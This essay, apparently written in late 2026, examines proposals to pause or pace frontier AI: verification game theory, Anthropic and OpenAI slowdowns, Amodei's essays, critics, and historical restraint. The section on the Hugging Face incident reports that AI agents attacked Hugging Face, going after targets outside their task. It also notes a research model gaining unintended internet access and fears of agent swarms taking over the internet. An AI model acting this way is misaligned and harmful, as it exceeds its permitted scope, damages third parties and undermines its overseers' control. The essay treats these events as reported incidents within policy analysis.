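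If both countries keep their promise, the gap between them stays the same, but both continue to add chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore has 16 times the compute it had on the first day, and its own research runs four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls only by about half, to 5.74 months, because extra chips do not help it copy.

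The leader then has less time to discover the violation and respond. If inspectors would uncover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

This chance has to reach about 32 percent, as in Gan's basic example, so *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, which cannot exceed the 1.5 that the country gains from a joint pause. Together, these conditions require the catch-up time, *w*, to be at least 6.89 months.

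| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The catch-up time passes the critical value after 18.9 months. From then on, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two countries would no longer be willing to pay for the inspections.

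Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the date means little. If compute doubled every three months, or if the leader took two months to restart its program, the limit would come after about 11 months. The model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so the agreement would fail sooner if inspections also exposed military secrets.

The assumption that a cheat wins by overtaking a paused rival is more questionable, because in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating helps only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps as a way to gain a military advantage.

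The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the leading country develops AI at full speed. Gan finds that at that risk, a country would at first rather stay paused than answer a violation by racing, so its rival could cheat without fear. The threat would become credible once six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, but the agreement would hold only until month 10.4. The institute's draft avoids this problem by threatening a violator's data centers rather than threatening to race, but that increases the risk of war.

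Like cheaper monitoring, requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the time limit, in this case from 18.9 to 25.5 months, because a joint pause would be safer and therefore worth more to them. To remove the limit altogether, governments would have to stop compute from growing, because that growth shortens the catch-up time. The institute's draft comes close to this by letting the council cap chip production at little more than the number needed to replace old chips. Such a cap would also prevent most of the overhang.

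Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, much longer than any agreement in Gan's examples, though he models a pause of only three years. Letting other countries catch up would make the pause harder to sustain. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start at Gan's baseline cost. Public research might make monitoring cheaper, and Plan A depends on that effect being large enough to make up for the smaller lead.

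### What the United States and China have agreed

All these plans need the United States and China to cooperate. In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime its "linchpin". By September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that month that the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents after the meeting.

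Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it would work.

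jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little. According to the Chinese account quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A government could endorse that phrase without slowing its training of AI models. Neither country has announced a limit on training, a register of chips or a right to inspect the other's data centers. A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

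There are some signs of concern in Beijing. Three days before the leaders met, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs notes that the article did not call for a slowdown, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

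A hotline for incidents between American and Chinese officials is still a practical start. Scher and colleagues include such hotlines among the steps governments could take immediately, and they expect countries to build trust through these measures before accepting limits. Plan A allows about three years for negotiation, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

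## AI company leaders and staff call for a slower pace in 2026

An AI company can stop a training run whenever its leaders choose, while governments could take years to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions, and other companies adopted similar policies. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

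### Conditional promises to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the pause letter. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they might be, with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft at each higher level. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

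The promise amounted to a small moratorium with conditions for starting and ending, but Anthropic could rewrite it. The company defined the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later, which proved difficult. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Some of the strictest safeguards also seemed to be more than one company could achieve alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

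Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". The company now lists the precautions it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which it aims to follow when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It also promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

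Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the promise had not been tested when the company gave it up. The reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, stopping only if rivals stop is sensible, but it requires being able to see what the rivals are doing.

### Asking for the option to slow down

Amodei and Demis Hassabis had already favored a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in January. In June, Anthropic's research arm explained why the matter was becoming urgent in a report titled "When AI Builds Itself". The report disclosed that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the report's two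 authors, thought some models might be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years.

The share of a company's code that AI writes is a rough measure of this danger, because people can still decide what to build and which experiments to run even when AI writes most of the code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some critics were unconvinced by the warning.

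Clark and his co-author wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Nolan (2026) overstated this in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reporting that the company was urging a global pause. CFR, an American think tank, quotes the pair's condition that several well-funded laboratories in multiple countries would have to agree. According to an analysis from Fudan University, they thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, because that laboratory would fall behind without making the others any safer.

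In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" such research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The AI Daily Brief reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

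In 2022, safety researchers had hesitated to propose a slowdown partly because they worked for AI companies or had friends there. In 2026, people near the top of those companies were asking for tools that would let them slow down. Signing did not require anyone to slow their own work, and signatories could disagree about when anyone should use the tools. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves without waiting for the government.

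People also used the word "pace" to mean different things, which obscured a disagreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability gets built, which could involve a long halt. Amodei later used it to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and said that it did not mean halting training.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's halts

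That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made the danger much easier to picture because the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the attack injured nobody and did little economic damage but left many people far more worried about how well the leading companies supervised their models.

OpenAI then slowed down three times in two months. In August it said it would delay its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, though it released the model on September 3. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the third and broadest slowdown, in which the company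 stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI made these halts to deal with particular problems and then resumed. They show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without waiting for its rivals to stop too. They are weak evidence about a longer halt, because competitors could not gain much in so short a time.

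### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the same week that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about extinction. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could be catastrophic, perhaps taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

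Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research. In his view a pause had made little sense in 2023, but researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.

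2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support for legal reasons, since competition law restricts deals between rivals.

3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's.

The first step gives companies a way to find out whether their rivals are being careful, which the revised scaling policy lacked. Evaluators with an office, a badge and a company laptop would be hard to deceive for long, but they could report only what the company's contract or the law allowed.

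Amodei divided the third step into several agreements, each harder to reach than the last, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because an extra missile adds little to a large arsenal, while a small lead in self-improving AI might keep growing.

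Amodei also wanted to keep export controls on chips. The controls help preserve the American lead, which gives American companies room to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust an American offer to slow down together.

### The replies and the White House accord

Sam Altman replied that he agreed with the need to "pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. He welcomed federal safety standards but didn't think companies had to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk, who had also signed the 2023 letter, was by then both competing with Anthropic and selling it data center capacity.

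President Trump opposed new restrictions, but on September 29 he gathered industry leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the accord's title does not refer only to AI that far exceeds humans.

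The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also leaves room for later federal laws, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These measures overlap with Amodei's first step but do not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

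### The November proposals in numbers

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in mid-November. On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with more specific commitments. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be built safely.

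Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. States could still pass stricter laws. To slow recursive self-improvement, the law would also make developers wait after training a significantly more capable model, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

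Anthropic will try a 14-day version without waiting for a law. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text and other data. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks "very substantial" because American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month American lead over China that Finke estimated.

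A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 50 percent faster. Researchers using the old model for 14 days would do as much as they could have done in 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait would delay progress by less than five days. The effects add up over several generations of models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the total effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. These are the median delays:

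| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. If these forecasts are roughly right, the pretraining delay would slow AI the least of the measures, although it sounds the most like a pause.

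### Critics who want much more

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. He assumed that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during the waits.

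Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, even if its competitors don't. Supporters call this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it that November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote replies defending SURA.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, stopping alone looks worse than continuing. But this assumes that Anthropic would win the race and that its stopping would not persuade anyone else to stop. Suppose a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. If Anthropic is certain to win, stopping is better only if it has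 at least a 57 percent chance of causing that halt. If Anthropic has only an even chance of winning, the figure falls to 29 percent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how governments and other companies would react if a leading developer stopped.

Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. The group does not want Anthropic to stop forever, and if China were determined to race regardless, it would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States does not have that long a lead, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary.

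Mowshowitz objects more to the assumption behind the proposals. Amodei believes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract employees and customers, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for this. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and thinks its efforts to stay ahead push other companies to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, but says a leader also has more influence over other companies' safety practices. Other companies have adopted scaling policies, which is some evidence of that influence, but Anthropic's retreat in February shows that competition can also weaken safety practices.

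### Critics who suspect a business motive

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the September essay an argument for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Established companies can often afford testing and audits more easily than small competitors, and export controls would limit Chinese rivals' access to chips. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for caution while it sold shares. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that its share price rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the day of the second essay.

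One day's trading is weak evidence of anyone's motives, and some of the proposals would cost Anthropic money. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it costs Anthropic most when it is ahead of its competitors. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A rule can benefit the company proposing it and still make AI safer. The more practical concern is that a company may break a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and Anthropic had already withdrawn one that year.

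Outsiders also can't easily tell how much difference the pretraining delay makes. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic allowed them to publish their findings.

### What actually slowed

By early December, the confirmed slowdowns were OpenAI's short halts, the delay to Astra, and Anthropic's postponed pretraining run. Companies kept releasing new models throughout the fall. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*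 (November 2026).

The models also improved quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, had been rising by about 14 points a year. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by the Astra model that OpenAI had released in September. At the usual rate, the record would have risen by less than three points in those two months. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

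Developers had probably done much of the work on these models before Amodei's first essay, so the fall releases are a poor test of whether he and Altman meant what they said. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear in the models it releases in 2027.

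## Were the early dismissals right?

By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slower pace, which most technologists had spent two decades calling impossible or harmful. Their change of mind doesn't prove the early dismissals wrong, because an argument that was sound at the time can fail later as the facts change.

| Argument | On what people knew from 2000 to 2014 | By December 2026 |
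|---|---|---|
| Technology is inevitable | Too strong, since people had already held back several technologies | Still unproven, though nobody has held back anything quite like AI |
| Nobody could enforce a halt | Reasonable, since inspectors had nothing specific to look for | Wrong about very large training runs, still largely right about research |
| Enforcement would take a totalitarian state | Reasonable for all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, exaggerated for anything narrower | Probably wrong for a halt of a few years, possibly right for one of several decades |
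| A halt would give up too much good | Right about genetics | Weaker against a limit on frontier AI alone |
| Careless rivals would win | Right about one country stopping alone | Still right about that, but not about a joint halt |
| It is too early to help | Right about detailed rules, wrong about preparation | No longer true |

### Technologies that people held back

Max More cited the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that governments could not hold a technology back. The record was better than he suggested. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. There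 were also serious failures. Iraq ran a secret program in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the main treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Biologists showed restraint before anyone had been hurt. In 1974, about two years after the first experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop some of this work, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At Asilomar in February 1975, scientists replaced the halt with rules that matched the precautions to the risk. Riskier work required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US government made similar rules a condition of research funding in 1976, then loosened them within a few years as the risks came to seem smaller. The halt worked because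 the field was small and depended heavily on public money, and because researchers knew which experiments worried them. Since it lasted only about seven months, it is a precedent for a pause but not for relinquishment.

Joy's favorite example, biological weapons, is weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then built the largest biological weapons program ever, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed, so Joy's critics could have used it against him. Joy did call for inspections, which the treaty lacked, and their absence helps explain how the Soviet government hid such a large program for so long.

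Restraint has lasted better with human cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, even though the United States has no federal law against it. Grace pointed out that many countries also avoid genetically modifying people, without any explicit agreement. A Chinese scientist broke that norm in 2018 by editing the genes of embryos that became three children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. But cloning seldom works (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts) and few people want to clone a person, so human cloning is easier to forgo than AI.

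Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is a better test because it might be enormously valuable. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from Grace's research group AI Impacts, estimates that it could provide $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits at about a thousandth of the cost. Yet opponents have stopped even small experiments. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, joined environmental groups in opposing a Harvard balloon flight in Sweden. The flight would only have tested equipment, but the Swedish space company canceled it, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024. Opponents argue that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that is hard to show without experiments.

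This restraint is starting to weaken. A leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of research papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold in two years. Since 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, has released sulfur dioxide from balloons without waiting for scientists to agree.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases like this, in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. In the cases it has studied, strong social norms backed by regulation could outweigh very large benefits. Regulators were also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. The main doubt about these cases is how much money anyone stood to make. Geoengineering, for example, would help billions of people a little, so no company could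 collect more than a fraction of its value.

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. He collected about 160 possible cases, including weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, but warned that many needed more study. Some may not be cases of restraint. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

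A few solid cases of restraint refute the claim that people always build what they can, and much of this evidence was available in 2000. Kurzweil and More could have made the narrower, more plausible claim that AI would be unusually hard to hold back.

### How AI differs

| Technology | Private profit | Military value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Little yet | Uncertain | Easy for trained biologists |
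| Biological weapons | None | Limited, because they are hard to control | Moderate for a state |
| Nuclear weapons | Little | Very high | Hard, because the materials are scarce |
| Human cloning | Small | None | Moderate for a skilled laboratory |
| Geoengineering | Small, because the benefits are shared | Small | Easy on a small scale |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | Hard to train, very easy to copy afterward |

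Maas lists several conditions that have made restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to a useful product with nothing to sell along the way, control by one institution, and public dislike. AI companies, however, can sell each model while they build the next one. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He still thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change which uses of a technology make money. But lawmakers would have to pass such regulation over the objections of companies that already profit from AI.

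The most important difference may be that AI models are easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model, whereas inspectors could account for the uranium from South Africa's bombs.

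AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power plants may be about twice as dangerous as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone. The same problem weakened Brown and Duguid's comparison with nuclear power.

### Nothing to inspect in 2000

McGinnis and the other critics had good reasons to doubt that anyone could enforce a ban. Nobody knew which research would lead to advanced AI, so there was no specific activity to forbid. No essential ingredient looked scarce either. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the processing power of a human brain by about 2020. More than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, compared with three today.

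The critics were right that computing would become cheap. One H100 chip does about 80 times as many operations per second as the fastest supercomputer of 2000, though at lower precision. But developers' demand for computing grew faster than its price fell. That supercomputer would have needed about 50,000 years to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4.

The critics could hardly have predicted this in detail, or known that one company in Taiwan would end up making most of the essential chips, but they could have allowed for the possibility. Joy and Kurzweil both based their forecasts on growth in computing power, so it was reasonable to ask whether the developer with the most computing power would lead. Berglas came close in 2009, when he proposed limits on new processors. Among the critics, only McGinnis explicitly allowed for such a change.

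The objection may become correct again. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After a little more than nine years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster, a single H100 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP training run that now takes 29,000. But a halt would probably slow this progress.

Barnett thinks better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. He also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he urges governments to track chips and develop inspection methods before they decide whether to halt development. A government that did this would lose relatively little even if it never wanted a halt, but if it waited, it might no longer be able to enforce one.

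### Inspectors and police states

Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian rule was fair if Joy's proposal is read very broadly. Much of the dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics required only knowledge, so a government that tried to stop it might have had to watch most universities and many private homes.

Current proposals are much narrower. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope to exempt consumer computers. They suggest that stopping chip production might be enough to delay dangerous AI by decades if nobody has yet built the hardware it needs. This would require monitoring chip factories rather than people. But that condition became much harder to rely on as the world's stock of chips grew and AI began to speed up its own development.

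Critics in 2000 also knew of a relevant precedent. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear weapons sites despite decades of distrust, and the inspections did not require either country to monitor its citizens' private lives. AI inspections would be more intrusive in one respect, because many of the sites belong to private companies.

Limits on research come closer to what Kurzweil feared, because governments would have to keep track of researchers. About four million Americans already have security clearances that restrict what they may discuss, but they accept those restrictions in return for a job. A research ban would also bind people who had never agreed to such restrictions. And if a home computer could eventually train or run a dangerous model, governments would have to end the exemption for consumers.

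That makes the length of a halt very important. A few years of inspections at large data centers would restrict most people's freedom no more than existing controls on nuclear material do. Over several decades, algorithms could improve so much that enforcing the halt would require the kind of surveillance that Kurzweil and Belrose considered unacceptable.

Some people fear that even a modest halt would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares them to a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. This is a good answer to the worry that humanity might lose interest in AI, but not to the worry that officials would refuse to give up their power over it.

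### Lost cures and careless rivals

Kurzweil was right that stopping genetic engineering would hold back medicine. A broad halt in 2000 would probably have prevented the mRNA vaccines that helped save millions of lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody has released the engineered plague that Joy feared, and gray goo remains fiction. Twenty-six years without a disaster cannot rule out a rare one, but Joy's proposal would certainly have done great harm.

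Joy's fear of intelligent machines has aged better, which makes the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, who wanted to slow only AI, look perceptive. Most campaigners now want a still narrower limit, on only the most powerful models, which would let doctors keep the AI tools they have. The medical objection still applies to any cures that only a much stronger model could find.

More's warning about unilateral disarmament also still holds for a country that stops for years while its rivals continue. His objection to a joint halt was that six billion people would never agree to it. That objection is weaker now, because a halt to frontier AI would depend at first on a few governments and companies.

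### Could a halt come too early?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He compared research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He held the same view of a pause at the time, saying in October 2023 that pausing didn't make much sense to him.

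Amodei is probably right about alignment experiments, since researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how a swarm of a thousand agents might cooperate in an attack. But experiments are only one use for extra time. Amodei himself says that slowing down in 2026 would give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. The public could have started that discussion without waiting for better models.

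Verification is also slow work that people could have started earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspection methods need substantial time for testing and installation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) recommends developing and piloting the technology, then having expert attackers try to break it, and only then manufacturing it widely. More money can speed up each stage, but the stages still have to happen in order, because it makes little sense to mass-produce a device before knowing whether it works.

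Funders had done little to shorten the wait. Baker and colleagues reported $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one approach, which builds the checks into chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware methods in 2025. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was about seven times the 2024 amount.

Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite view from Amodei in a 2023 post, *We're not ready*. He put the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10 percent. He thought that protecting models from theft could take years and that even decades might not be enough for alignment. He would have paused AI development worldwide at once if it had been up to him, but he was less sure about a pause that covered only some developers.

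If every developer had paused for six months in 2023 and then continued at the usual rate, engineers and diplomats would have had an extra six months before each later model. Overhang might have reduced that gain. Alignment researchers would have gained less, because they would have had no extra time with each new model. Six months was too short for most of the slow work, which is a better criticism of the 2023 letter than that it came too early.

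The objection was stronger before 2014. Nobody could have drafted a useful compute threshold in 2000, and a ban on the leading AI methods might have missed neural networks, which most researchers then neglected. Social norms, unlike detailed laws, could have been established that early. AI Impacts found that scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young, as they did at Asilomar. It doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI now that so many people have built careers in the field.

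### What the dismissals may have cost

If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, a worried engineer has a reason to build it first and more carefully. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build AGI himself. People who feared AI also helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the main competitors in the present race. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false.

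Amodei defends his decision to build AI by arguing that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because developers can change it through how they work. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

It is hard to know whether the world would be safer without these companies. Google and Facebook had the money and researchers to build similar systems, but might have done so several years later with smaller safety teams. A delay would have helped only if people had used it well, and very few people in those years were working on how to enforce a halt.

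Dismissing the early calls may also have let opposition to a halt grow. Peter Barnett expects restraint to become harder as companies gain political influence and people come to depend on AI at work and at home. In 2005 there was no AI industry with more than $100 million to spend on elections, but there was also much less evidence that AI was dangerous.

Joy's essay is the best available test of what earlier advocacy could have achieved. It had a famous author and a large audience, yet no government adopted its proposal. Campaigners in the next decade would have had no chatbot to show voters, and governments would have had no scarce chips to control.

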